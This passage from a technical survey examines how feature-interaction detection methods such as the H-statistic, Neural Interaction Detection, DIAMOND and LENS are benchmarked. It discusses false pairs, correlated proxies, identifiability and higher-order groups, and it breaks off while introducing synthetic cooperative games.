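More data can make ε arbitrarily small, but the false pair still scores 1. On the formula, ε is exactly zero, so the surface for features 3 and 4 is flat and H² is 0/0. A program that treats 0/0 as zero ranks the true pair first. The method therefore passes on the formula but fails on models arbitrarily close to it. No other value of H² for the flat surface would remove this jump, because a nearly flat surface can have any H² from 0 to 1, depending on its shape.

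Oh's functions have less extreme main effects but the same weakness. In 5x3x4, with inputs between 0 and 1, the main effects account for six sevenths of the product's variance, so the planted pair has an H² of 1/7. Two irrelevant features will outrank it if M is less than six times Δ on their faint surface. In the exclusive-or function, the planted pair has no main effects, so its H² is 1, the maximum. It is unclear why the forests were unaffected, but the formula implies that their planted pairs had a lower M/Δ than the irrelevant pairs.

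Gao and Sun prove that when pair u has a stronger interaction than pair v, H² ranks v first if and only if M/Δ is larger for u than for v. They then looked for such reversals in boosted trees fitted to functions with known interactions. H² reversed 7.5 per cent of the comparisons between a true and a false pair that Δ alone ordered correctly. In the reversed comparisons, the median M/Δ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, which correspond to H² values of 0.0014 and 0.0096. Both values are small enough that a reader would call both pairs additive, but the ranking depends on the difference between them.

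Even with a reversal rate of 7.5 per cent, false pairs can fill much of the top of a list. In one run on F4 with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest values of Δ, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features, with Δ four to five orders of magnitude smaller than the weakest true pair's. Over a larger set of runs, pairs of irrelevant features made up 88 per cent of the false pairs in the H-statistic's top 15. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of irrelevant features, so some are likely to have a strongly non-additive shape by chance.

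Ranking by Δ alone, the score that Gao and Sun call energy, avoids the problem. Adding any function of a single feature to the model leaves Δ unchanged but can push H² arbitrarily close to zero. Ranking by energy is also guaranteed to be correct if the fitted model is close enough to the formula. Let d be the root mean square residual of the weakest interacting pair in the formula, and let e be the largest error in any of the model's surfaces, measured in the same way. A false pair's residual is then at most e and a true pair's is at least d − e, so every true pair ranks above every false one if e is less than half of d. The guarantee covers only pairs that interact on average, which excludes pairs such as (8, 9) in F5 on the original input range.

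In the example, the H-statistic correctly gives features 3 and 4 a share of 1, because they affect the fitted model only through their interaction. But the share is a poor guide to which interactions are large, and methods score well on the ranking tests by finding large ones.

### Main effects and interactions can change places

Training can also move part of the function from the main effects to the interactions, or the reverse. Tsang and colleagues saw both when they compared ordinary networks with networks that had a subnetwork for each feature. Each subnetwork had only one input, so it could not produce an interaction, and a penalty on the main network's weights favored learning the main effects in the subnetworks.

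The subnetworks raised the AUC of Neural Interaction Detection from 0.85 to 0.996 on F4 and from 0.79 to 0.85 on F2. Tsang and colleagues explain that the ordinary network models main effects in these functions as spurious interactions with other features. For instance, the main effect of feature 9 has to pass through the same hidden units that combine the other features.

An identity from their appendix, here with every weight set to 1 or −1, illustrates a related difficulty:

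max(x1 + x2, 0) − max(−x1 − x2, 0) = x1 + x2.

Two hidden units together compute a plain sum. But Neural Interaction Detection scores each unit separately from its weights, giving the input pair 1 for each unit and 2 in total. Tsang and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, because training leaves the weights slightly unequal. But the score can be misleading even when the units only nearly cancel. If the second unit's output weight were −0.99, the score would be 1.99, while the second difference between the corners −1 and 1 would be only 0.02.

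The low AUC on F4 could therefore have two causes. The ordinary network may compute interactions that F4 does not contain, or its weights may suggest interactions that the network does not compute. Second differences calculated on the same network would distinguish these causes. Oh's first level cannot, because it uses a formula, and methods that read weights or tree structure need a trained or built model. Tsang and colleagues had a similar problem with x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, which their method often reports as one three-way interaction. They could not tell whether the method or the network had merged the three pairs.

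On F6 the subnetworks lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70 because they learned the term √(x8² + x9² + x10²) as the three parabolas described earlier. A sum of parabolas approximates this term well over the whole range of the inputs. For independent inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the best fit has a coefficient of 0.53 on x8² + x9² + x10² and accounts for 96 per cent of the term's variance.

Tsang and colleagues call these parabolas spurious main effects, but "spurious" seems the wrong word. Lengerich and colleagues define an interaction as the variation that no smaller set of features can explain. By that definition, at most 4 per cent of this term's variance is interaction, and the network with subnetworks had split the term about correctly. It lost points because the answer key counts (8, 9), (8, 10) and (9, 10) as true pairs whatever their strength. Part of the ordinary network's 0.98 may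 even come from a mistake, since that network had to represent the parabolas in shared hidden units, where the weight-based score counts them as interactions.

An explanation method can also mistake a main effect for interactions when the model has not done so. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) reported that smoking had almost no main effect in a forest that predicts medical charges, and that nearly all its influence came from interactions with age and body mass index. The synthetic tests in that text used only fitted forests, and the method appeared to pass them. In the later work with two levels, Oh traces the finding to a rule that credited a feature with its own effect only if that feature alone could match the full model's accuracy. Without that rule, smoking's average effect is about $7,800 on its own, compared with $8,200 in context.

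### Which answer key?

The formula and the fitted model can have very different interactions even when the model predicts well. When they differ, benchmark designers have to choose which one to treat as the truth.

One of the functions made for Archipelago contains a logical rule about three features and another that requires 20 features to equal 1. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* trains a network on data from this function to study a model that predicts accurately without preserving the planted interactions. As in the earlier tests with such rules, the data probably contains no row that satisfies the 20-feature rule. A network that ignored this rule would almost never be wrong, but it would lack 190 of the function's 193 interacting pairs. A method that correctly reported their absence would be scored as missing nearly all the interactions if the formula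 were used as the answer key.

As with scores for single features, the right standard for testing an explanation depends on its purpose. An auditor of that network needs to compare the explanation with the network itself, while a scientist who studies the process behind the data needs to compare it with the formula. But a test against the formula measures the training and the explanation together, so a poor result may mean that the network needs more training data rather than that the explanation method needs improving.

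Using the trained model as the answer key requires choosing a definition of interaction and calculating it for every pair of features in the model. Any method that calculates exactly that definition then gets a perfect score automatically, as TreeSHAP-IQ would on trees if its own exact values were the key. The formula is a more neutral key because the common definitions agree about most of the planted pairs. It is sensible to report two comparisons. Comparing the formula with exact scores on the fitted model shows what training changed, and comparing those exact scores with the method's estimates shows what the method got wrong.

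Gao and Sun propose a third standard, under which an interaction is real if the same learning algorithm, trained on independent rows, learns it again at a strength that matters. This needs no formula, so it also works on real data. They trained two models on separate parts of a French motor insurance dataset. In the first model, the interaction between vehicle age and brand was the strongest of the 36 pairs, and the second model reproduced 78 per cent of its pattern. The interaction between vehicle age and region was the fifth strongest, but the second model reproduced only 3 per cent of it. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, and these were about the same size but mostly differed for particular regions.

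The interaction between vehicle age and region changes the first model's predictions for real customers, so an auditor of that model would want to know about it, but an actuary designing next year's tariff should leave it out. Gao and Sun's standard suits the actuary's purpose, but it is not the same as the generating function. Two models trained by the same algorithm can make the same mistake, and the standard counts a mistaken interaction as real if it recurs on every sample. Gao and Sun acknowledge that their synthetic tests, which use the formula as the answer key, therefore measure a different kind of error from the one their method is designed to control.

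### Equally accurate models

If a single trained model can miss real interactions or learn false ones, examining many models may help. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a small tolerance of a reference model's loss. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* measures how much an interaction varies across such a set. Each model's score is the rise in loss from replacing both features with unrelated values, minus the sum of the rises from replacing each feature alone.

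Finding all the models in the set is infeasible, so the method makes variants of a single network by multiplying each input by a number near 1, and keeps those whose loss stays within the tolerance. If a model equals x1x2 exactly and its inputs are independent and average zero, multiplying x1 by 0.9 adds a mean squared error of 1 per cent of the target's variance and weakens the interaction by 10 per cent. A small tolerance therefore allows a noticeable range of interaction strengths. The range could be wider among networks trained from scratch, since rescaling the inputs of one network finds only some of the models in the set.

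The paper's opening example is less convincing than the general idea. It uses the two formulas for the roots of ax² + bx + c = 0,

(−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a and (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a,

as two error-free models with different interactions. Fix a at 1, and let b be 3 or 4 and c be 1 or 2. The second difference for b and c is +0.30 in the first formula and −0.30 in the second. The interactions do differ, but so do the predictions, and both models are free of error only because the task accepts either root. If two models gave the same output for every input, any score that depends only on the outputs would have to be the same for both. Equally accurate models can disagree about interactions when the task leaves the answer open, when they make different errors, or when they differ on inputs that the test data do not cover.

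Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, sampled Rashomon sets for a problem with a known answer and concluded that a set of models can come closer to the true attributions than a single model does. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives a more cautious rationale, which is that researchers who study a Rashomon set hope some of its models reflect the process that generated the data. Accuracy alone does not guarantee that any of them do. Networks trained on the 20-feature rule would probably all fail to learn it, and their agreement would then not be evidence that the 190 pairs do not interact. When a bank customer asks about a refusal, the other models in the set are irrelevant because only one model made the decision.

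## When do methods report interactions that were not planted?

All ten functions in F1–F10 contain interactions, so the suite cannot show what a method reports when there are none. A ranking always puts some pair first, but a method that sets its own cutoff can return an empty list, and a purely additive function tests whether it does. Gao and Sun use sin(x6) + 0.5x7² + 0.5x8, which is their sparse design without its three products. Two of these main effects are curved, which makes the test harder because a model that fits a curve slightly wrong may compensate with a small interaction.

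The inputs of F1–F10 are also independent, which real features rarely are. Gao and Sun therefore add two designs in which features 2 and 3 are noisy copies of features 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.9. One design has only main effects, in features 0, 1 and 4, and the other has the interaction x0x1 and small main effects. Feature 2 does not appear in the second design's formula, but if all four features are standard normal, the product x2x1 explains 81 per cent of the variance of x0x1. The product x2x3, which contains neither of the original features, explains 66 per cent. The answer key counts only (0, 1) as true, so a method loses points for each of the three pairs in which a copy replaces one or both of the original features.

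### Comparing features with copies that carry no signal

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the target beyond what the original features carry. Since a knockoff adds nothing that helps a model predict the target, its score shows how high a score can be by chance.

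*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) applied this idea to interactions in neural networks. It generates one knockoff per feature and trains the network on the features and knockoffs together. The first layer joins each feature to its own knockoff in one unit, with equal starting weights, so that the two compete during training. An ordinary interaction score, computed from the weights or from second derivatives, then ranks all pairs, including those that contain knockoffs.

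Ranking pairs by their uncorrected interaction scores identified nearly all the true pairs on F1–F10 but also included too many false ones. Two features with strong main effects tend to get a higher interaction score than two random features, even if neither pair interacts. Knockoffs have no main effects, so they are not a fair comparison for such a pair. DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing a pair's score by the geometric mean of its two single-feature scores. This division should inflate the scores of features that have almost no effect, as the H-statistic's does. But it should inflate the knockoffs' scores in the same way, so it probably reduces power rather than adding false pairs. In the tests, the corrected method's false discovery rate stayed well below its target.

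DIAMOND, by the same three researchers and Yifan Jiang, replaces the division with a regression. The regression predicts each pair's interaction score from the two features' identities and their single-feature scores, and DIAMOND keeps the residual. It also works with other models, such as boosted trees and transformers.

To choose a cutoff, both methods estimate how many of the pairs above it are false. If a false pair contains one relevant feature, its irrelevant partner is equally likely to be an original feature or a knockoff. If both members are irrelevant, four combinations are equally likely: two originals, two knockoffs, and one of each in either order.

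Suppose 20 pairs of original features lie above the cutoff, along with five mixed pairs and two pairs of knockoffs. The two knockoff pairs suggest that two of the 20 pairs have two irrelevant members, and they also account for four of the mixed pairs. The fifth mixed pair suggests one more false pair, with one irrelevant member. The estimate is therefore 3/20 = 0.15. In general it is

(mixed pairs − knockoff pairs) / pairs of original features,

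and DIAMOND returns the longest list for which this is no higher than the target, which is 0.2 in the tests on F1–F10. (DeepROCK's printed formula divides by all the pairs above the cutoff, knockoffs included. That would give 3/27, or 0.11, which looks too optimistic.)

This count has no category for pairs of relevant features that do not interact with each other. Only the correction for main effects can prevent the methods from reporting such pairs as interactions.

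Chen and colleagues also ran DIAMOND with knockoffs they intended to be poor, made by shuffling each column separately. The false discovery rate stayed below the target, and they concluded that the method is robust to poor knockoffs. But the inputs of F1–F10 are independent, so shuffling a column gives a nearly valid knockoff. The experiment would have been informative with correlated features, because shuffling destroys the correlation that a knockoff has to preserve.

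On real data, the number of false pairs depends on interpretation. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, DeepROCK reported 17 interactions between proteins in fruit-fly embryos when it used the network's weights. Nine were on a list of well-known interactions, and three more were in a database of experiments. The other five were in neither, and the target allows fewer than two false pairs on average. The list of known interactions is incomplete, so some of the five may be real. DeepROCK explains them by indirect links, as DIAMOND does for its fruit-fly pairs, but such links are easy to find in a densely connected system.

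### Checking a pattern in a second model

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, needs no artificial features. It relies on the observation that two models trained on separate data make partly different mistakes. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the rows into three parts and train a "discovery" model on the first.
2. For every pair, compute the discovery model's partial-dependence table on a grid and subtract the main effects, as in the first section. The root mean square of the residuals is the pair's strength, and it determines the pair's place in the ranking.
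3. Train a "confirmation" model with the same algorithm on the second part.
4. Compute the confirmation model's residual tables, using rows from the third part. Multiply the two models' tables cell by cell, average the products, and divide by the mean square of the discovery table. This gives the replication ratio.
5. Multiply the ratio by the pair's strength to get the reproduced strength. Keep the pair if this is significantly above a minimum, after a correction for testing all the pairs at once.

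In the small table in the first section, the residuals were 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows and −13.3 and 13.3 in the third. If the confirmation model's residuals have the same pattern at 80 per cent of the size, the ratio is 0.8. If they are −13.3 and 13.3 in the first row and 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the other two, the interaction is just as strong but the ratio is −0.5, so LENS drops the pair.

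The minimum in the last step is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2 per cent of the standard deviation of the predictions. The third number is the floor discussed in the section on planted labels. LENS needs it because two models can make the same mistake. For example, a small tree fitted to the additive function x1 + x2, where both inputs are −1 or 1, might split on x1 first and then on x2 only where x1 is 1. It would predict 2 and 0 where x1 is 1, and −1 for both values of x2 where x1 is −1. Its second difference would be 2 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, although the function's is zero. A tree grown in the same way on new data would have the same interaction, so the replication ratio would be close to 1.

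Without the floor, LENS with networks reported an average of 403 pairs out of 1,225 on the additive function. Gao and Sun found that nearly all of these pairs were very weak, with a median reproduced strength of 0.16 per cent of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24 per cent for the true pairs in the sparse design.

The floor alone does not prevent false pairs either. When Gao and Sun applied it only to the discovery model, boosted trees gave about three false pairs in every additive run. The function's three features with main effects form three pairs, so these are probably the false ones. Requiring both models' interactions to exceed the floor, without comparing their patterns, still gave false pairs in every run. Both models had leftover interaction in these pairs, but in different cells of the table.

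Using a second model leaves less training data for each, since each is trained on only a third of the rows. Computing time is less of a problem, because LENS trains two models however many features there are. A run with 50 features took about four minutes.

### Fifty features and no interactions

Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND and four other procedures that return a list, using 20 random seeds per design. The first three result columns below are for functions without interactions, where the average false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of runs that return any pair. These functions and the sparse design have 50 features, and F1–F10 have 30.

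| Method | Model | Additive: runs with any pair | Additive: mean pairs reported | Additive, correlated: runs with any pair | Sparse: FDP | Sparse: power | F1–F10: FDP | F1–F10: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | boosted trees | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| LENS | network | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| DIAMOND | boosted trees | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
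| DIAMOND | network | 0.65 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| H-statistic test | boosted trees | 1.00 | 25.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| iLOCO-Split | boosted trees | 0.45 | 9.3 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| iLOCO-MP | trees | 1.00 | 609.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| FAST | additive model with pairs | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

On F1–F10, DIAMOND's false discovery proportion was 0.07 to 0.10, below its target of 0.2. On the additive functions, which have no interactions, that target allows false reports in 4 of 20 runs, but DIAMOND made them in 13 to 18. With boosted trees and independent inputs, the number of runs with false reports rose from 8 of 20 with 10 features to 18 of 20 with 50.

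Gao and Sun found that both features had main effects in 96 per cent of the false pairs DIAMOND reported with boosted trees. The trees had modelled a small part of the two features' curved main effects as an interaction between them. Knockoffs have no main effects that could be modelled this way, so they could not match the pair's score. DIAMOND's count has no category for these false pairs.

The cutoff rule probably contributes too. If the highest-scoring pair consists of two original features, a list with only that pair has an estimated false share of 0/1, so DIAMOND returns at least one pair. With 50 features and their knockoffs, there are 4,900 pairs to score, excluding each feature's pair with its own knockoff, and 1,225 of them consist of two originals. Even if the response were pure noise and the knockoffs were perfect, an original pair would come first in a quarter of the runs, already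 above the target false share of 0.2.

The standard knockoff filter for single features avoids this by adding one to the estimated number of false discoveries, so at a target of 0.2 it returns either no features or at least five. DIAMOND doesn't add one, which also explains why its lists hardly changed when Gao and Sun lowered the target to 0.05. For a list of fewer than five pairs, the estimated false discovery rate can be 0.2 or less only if it is zero or negative, and then it also meets the 0.05 target.

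The H-statistic's row is for a version of the test that Gao and Sun had to modify. The original procedure refits the model many times on data simulated from an additive model and ranks the real statistic among the simulated ones. With 100 refits, no p-value can be below 1/101, but keeping three pairs out of 1,225 requires p-values of about 1/63,000. The unmodified test reported no pairs in any of 440 runs, so it made no false discoveries but had no power. Gao and Sun replaced the ranks with a normal approximation, and the test then reported dozens of pairs. Most of the false pairs consisted of two irrelevant features, as in the H-statistic's rankings.

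iLOCO compares the prediction errors of models trained with both features, without one, without the other, and without either. The Split version retrains for every pair, and two trained models never differ by exactly the effect of the missing feature, so some of the random difference between them counts as interaction. The MP version uses 10,000 small models, each trained on a fifth of the rows and features. Selecting only the models that lack one feature changes how often every other feature appears, which gives a nonzero score even for an additive function. It reported half of all the candidate pairs.

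FAST is the pair-ranking step from the 2013 work by Lou and colleagues. Gao and Sun used validation error to choose how many pairs to keep, up to 20. On the sparse design, this procedure kept 20 pairs in every run, although only three were planted. A pair term can lower the error by correcting a badly fitted curve in one feature, so a lower validation error does not show that the two features interact.

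LENS produces the shortest lists of false pairs, but Gao and Sun chose its floor using pilot runs of these designs. When they halved the floor, LENS reported a pair in a third of additive runs with boosted trees and in 45 per cent of those with networks. The results on F1–F10, which were not used to choose the floor, are better evidence that LENS avoids false pairs, but they do not show how it would perform on a new additive function with steeper curves or fewer rows.

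### Correlated copies of interacting features

In the design with the interaction x0x1 and two noisy copies, most methods find the true pair, and most find other pairs as well.

| Method | Model | Mean pairs reported | FDP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | boosted trees | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| LENS | network | 1.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | boosted trees | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DIAMOND | network | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
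| H-statistic test | boosted trees | 87.4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| iLOCO-Split | boosted trees | 181.6 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| iLOCO-MP | trees | 588.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FAST | additive model with pairs | 8.9 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

DIAMOND's 0.12 with networks is low only because a run that reports no interactions counts as zero, and it missed the true pair in 16 of the 20 runs. LENS with boosted trees reported the true pair in 19 of the 20 runs, but in those same runs it also reported two pairs that included copied features (proxies).

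Gao and Sun reply that the proxies are real interactions of the fitted trees. When feature 2 is nearly the same as feature 0, a tree can split on either, so the trees represent part of the interaction with splits on feature 2. LENS tests what the model computes, and by that standard reporting these proxies is correct.

Much of the evidence supports the reported proxies. LENS computes the residual tables directly from the model's predictions, so when it lists a proxy, the effect of feature 2 on the averaged output does depend on feature 1. A second set of trees, trained on different rows, reproduced the proxies at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. The same procedure reported far fewer proxies with networks, so averaging over correlated inputs cannot be the only cause.

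The contrast between 0.67 and 0.03 exaggerates the difference between trees and networks, though. The networks had also learned the proxies, but mostly too weakly to pass the 2 per cent floor. With a floor of 1 per cent, the false discovery proportion with networks rises to 0.36, and with no floor it rises to 0.90. Raising the floor to 10 per cent removes nearly all the proxies from the trees' lists, but also removes 84 per cent of the stronger true pairs in F1–F10.

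To fill its table for features 1 and 2, LENS sets feature 2 to high and low values in every row and leaves feature 0 unchanged. Many of the resulting rows have a high feature 2 and a low feature 0, which almost never happens in the data. The proxies may be strongest in those rows, in which case they are real but make little difference to actual predictions. Gao and Sun did not measure how much of a proxy's strength comes from such rows.

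The other objection is that if a proxy is acceptable because it is in the model, DIAMOND's false pairs on the additive function are acceptable too. By Gao and Sun's own account, those pairs also exist in the fitted trees, which had spread main effects over them. The cases differ in strength, but Gao and Sun do not report how strong DIAMOND's false pairs were. Their reply therefore justifies LENS as a description of the trees, but two thirds of the list would still be wrong for a biologist who wants to know which genes interact.

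A method can reduce the problem of impossible rows by making only small changes. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of one feature into intervals and moves each row only from one end of its own interval to the other. It then fits an additive model to the resulting changes in the output. If the change depends on the value of another feature, the two features interact. In one test function, an irrelevant feature had a correlation of about 0.85 with the feature under study, and the method correctly left it out. But that test queried the formula rather than a trained model, and the irrelevant feature has no effect in the formula. The result shows that the explanation method does not create proxies, whereas in Gao and Sun's design the training creates them.

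SAILS also has a step for identifying the form of an interaction, and correlation between the features does impair that step. Checking whether an interaction is a product of one function of each feature requires a value of the second feature that occurs in every interval of the first. At a correlation of 0.85 there was no such value, so the check could not run.

### When the inputs leave the answer open

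Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, prove that in extreme cases no method can find the right interaction, because the data do not determine it. They study networks that forecast time series. The forecast is a sum of contributions, one for each source variable, and each contribution has the form

f(source) × g1(first modulator) × g2(second modulator) × …

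The factors g, called gates, are always positive. If a gate varies, its variable changes the effect of the source, so the variable and the source interact. Scaling every gate to average 1 prevents constants from being moved between factors.

Suppose that two modulators u and v are always equal in the data. A gate proportional to exp(u) then gives the same value in every row as a gate proportional to exp(v), so a model that contains an interaction with u but not v fits as well as one that contains an interaction with v but not u. Any product exp(au)·exp(bv) with a + b = 1 also fits equally well. These models differ only on inputs where u and v differ, and the data contain no such inputs, so collecting more rows from the same source would not help distinguish them.

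Their main theorem gives conditions under which the answer is unique. The contributions of different sources must be separable, meaning that no part of one can be attributed to another. The functions must be continuous, and the variables must take all combinations of values within their ranges. If two sets of gates then have the same product everywhere, their logarithms have the same sum. Changing one variable while holding the others fixed shows that its gates in the two sets can differ only by a constant factor, and the scaling makes that factor 1. The argument fails when u always equals v, because neither can change while the other is held fixed.

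The theorem concerns unlimited data. Strictly speaking, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves every combination possible, so the answer remains unique in principle. It just takes a great many rows to find it. Kuskova and colleagues therefore propose a continuous measure of how close the inputs are to collapse, the effective rank of their covariance matrix:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

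The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the inputs fill. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and the effective rank is 2/(1 + ρ²). This is 2 for uncorrelated features, 1.1 for a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for exact copies. Researchers can calculate it from the inputs alone, before training a model.

A high effective rank does not guarantee success, because it detects only linear relationships and is computed without the target. Kuskova and colleagues add a second check after training. They fit the model twice from different random starting points and see whether both fits identify the same modulator. They treat disagreement as strong evidence that the model has not reliably recovered an interaction, and agreement as only weak evidence that it has.

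They tested both checks on a synthetic series with two planted interactions. With uncorrelated modulators, the network identified both interactions in none of five runs on 1,000 time steps, four of five on 5,000, and all five on 25,000. When they raised the correlation between the modulators, keeping 25,000 steps, the effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54 out of a possible 4, and the network failed in all ten runs at correlations of 0.99 and 1. Results were erratic at intermediate correlations, so the effective rank identifies the extremes better than it predicts success at a moderate correlation.

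Three real datasets illustrate the possible outcomes. In the first, Kuskova and colleagues used hourly air measurements from four stations in Beijing. Chemistry suggests that temperature changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone. The effective rank was above 4, and temperature ranked as the strongest modulator at all four stations. They also expected wind speed to change the relation between fine and coarser particles. For this relation, the effective rank was about 3 or less, and wind speed was never the strongest modulator.

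The paper counts the second Beijing result as a failure to recover the interaction, but the dew point came first fairly consistently, at three of the four stations. The network may have found a real but unexpected interaction. Effective ranks are also hard to compare because the maximum depends on the number of variables and time lags. A value of 3.00 was the best case in the synthetic test, while about the same value was a warning sign in Beijing.

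The second dataset covers economic development in 265 countries and regions from 1970 to 2023. Kuskova and colleagues predicted in advance that investment would change the effect of natural-resource income on growth. The effective rank was high, at 4.47. (They give the maximum as 4, which is inconsistent with this value.) But the main modulator was investment in one fit and openness to trade in the other, and the model with interactions predicted new data slightly worse than the additive one. They conclude that there is no evidence of a stable interaction, but they don't claim that none exists.

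The third dataset contains the daily volatility of eight stock indices, which largely move together. The effective rank was below 2 for all four of the indices that were forecast, and two fits agreed on the strongest modulator only 44 per cent of the time. Yet within each fit, the strongest modulator typically scored between 1.9 and 5.8 times as high as the second. A large gap between a model's top two modulators is therefore no sign that the top one is right.

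Kuskova and colleagues argue that the inputs matter far more than the kind of model. Gao and Sun's correlated design is a partial counterexample. Its two features and two copies have an effective rank of about 2.2 out of 4, if all have variance 1, regardless of the model. Yet LENS with networks reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across three different numbers of features, while LENS with boosted trees nearly always added proxies.

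The two-seed check would not have flagged those proxies either, because they reappeared in trees trained on different rows in nearly every run. Training on different rows is a stricter test than the two-seed check, which uses the same rows for both fits, so a pattern that comes from noise in the sample can appear in both.

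## How are higher-order interactions and their sizes tested?

Most of the tests so far ask only which pairs interact. Finding larger groups and measuring the size of an interaction require other tests.

### Finding the whole group

Ten features form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, and forty features form about 1.1 trillion such groups. Additive Groves fits a restricted model for each group it tests, so it depends on ruling groups out early. In F5, for example, only two of the 120 triples, {1, 2, 3} and {8, 9, 10}, consist entirely of interacting pairs, so only those two need testing. If the first round missed one of their pairs, the search would skip a real triple.

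Neural Interaction Detection avoids a search by taking its candidate groups of features from the network's weights. At each unit in the first hidden layer, the two features with the largest absolute weights form one candidate, the top three form another, and so on up to all of them. With 140 units and 40 features, this gives at most 5,460 candidates. A group's score is the sum of its scores at the units where it was a candidate.

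This rule favours large groups. Suppose that three units have equal influence on the output and that their weights for features 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0.9, 0.8), (0.8, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.8, 1). Each unit has a different top pair, so each pair scores 0.9, the smaller of its two weights at the unit where it ranks first. The group {1, 2, 3} is a candidate at all three units and scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. This ranking is right if the function contains a three-way interaction.

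Tsang and colleagues compared Neural Interaction Detection with Additive Groves on F1–F10 by top-rank recall, the share of the true groups that rank above the first false one. They added Gaussian noise at several levels to both the features and the target. They describe the two methods' recall as similar, and Neural Interaction Detection ran orders of magnitude faster. The speed difference is convincing, but the evidence on recall is thin because they ran Neural Interaction Detection ten times on each function and could manage only one run of Additive Groves. With such a strict measure, one unlucky run can change the result a lot.

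They also counted how many feature groups from Neural Interaction Detection an additive model needed to predict as well as the network. The counts exclude groups contained in larger ones.

| Function | Planted groups | Their average size | Groups used (median) | Their average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| F5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| F7 | 4 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.7 |
| F10 | 4 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.3 |

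For F3 and F10, the number of groups and their average size match the formulas, although the groups themselves could still be wrong. For F5, the method used more groups than the formula contains, and they were smaller.

### Three pairs that look like a triple

Neural Interaction Detection often finds all three pairs in x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 when it ranks only pairs. When it ranks groups of any size, it often makes the mistake described earlier and reports {1, 2, 3}, and either the network or the method could be to blame. An identity shows how the method could fail even on a perfect network:

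x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 = ½(x1 + x2 + x3)² − ½x1² − ½x2² − ½x3².

A network can therefore compute the three pairwise interactions with units that all take the sum x1 + x2 + x3 as input, plus some main effects. Each unit has large weights for all three features, as in the example above, so {1, 2, 3} gets the highest score. Adding a subnetwork for each feature may even encourage this solution, because the subnetworks can compute the three squares.

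A third difference on the trained network would help show which explanation is right. It is the second difference for features 1 and 2 when feature 3 is high, minus that second difference when feature 3 is low. With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum of the three pairwise products gives (3 − 1 − 1 + 0) − (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) = 0, while the product x1x2x3 gives 1. If the network's third differences are close to zero, the network models the pairs as separate interactions and the error comes from reading its weights.

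A ranking that puts {1, 2, 3} first would have a top-rank recall of zero, even if the AUC for pairs were 1. Tests on F1–F10 cannot reveal this problem, because none of the ten functions has three features that all interact in pairs but never appear together in one term.

### Groups with no smaller traces

The hardest planted groups show no effect until all their members are considered together. Freda, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the limitations of relief-based algorithms in detecting higher-order interactions*, planted exclusive-or interactions of two to five features in simulated genetic data, with no noise, main effects or interactions among smaller subsets of the group. When the other members are averaged over, no pair in such a group shows an interaction, so a search that builds larger groups from averaged pairs has no pair to start from.

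The Relief algorithms tested work directly on data, without a trained model. They compare each row with similar rows. A feature gains points when its value differs between similar rows of opposite classes and loses points when it differs between similar rows of the same class. Each dataset had 1,600 rows and between 20 and 100 features. Each run was judged by the rank of its worst-ranked planted feature.

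All versions found the two-way interactions at every number of features, and one, ReliefF, also did well on the three-way interactions. Several versions found the four-way interactions among 20 features, but their success fell sharply at 40 features and was no better than random ordering at 100. The five-way interactions were hard to find even among 20 features. In earlier work, the planted features in four-way and five-way interactions had received strongly negative scores, so Freda and colleagues also ranked features by absolute score. This helped some versions find the four-way interactions, but only among 20 features.

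Freda and colleagues point out that these are worst cases, since real interactions may come with main effects or smaller interactions that help a search. The test is also easier in one respect than finding groups of interacting features, because Relief ranks single features, and even a perfect ranking would not show which ones interact with each other.

### Games whose coefficients are known

To test the size of an interaction, researchers need a correct number to compare with. Synthetic cooperative games supply one for the Shapley interaction indices. Such a game specifies the output v(S) for every set S of features that are present. The designer chooses some sets T, gives each a coefficient a_T, and adds the coefficient to the output whenever every feature in T is present:

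v(S) = the sum of a_T over all sets T contained in S.

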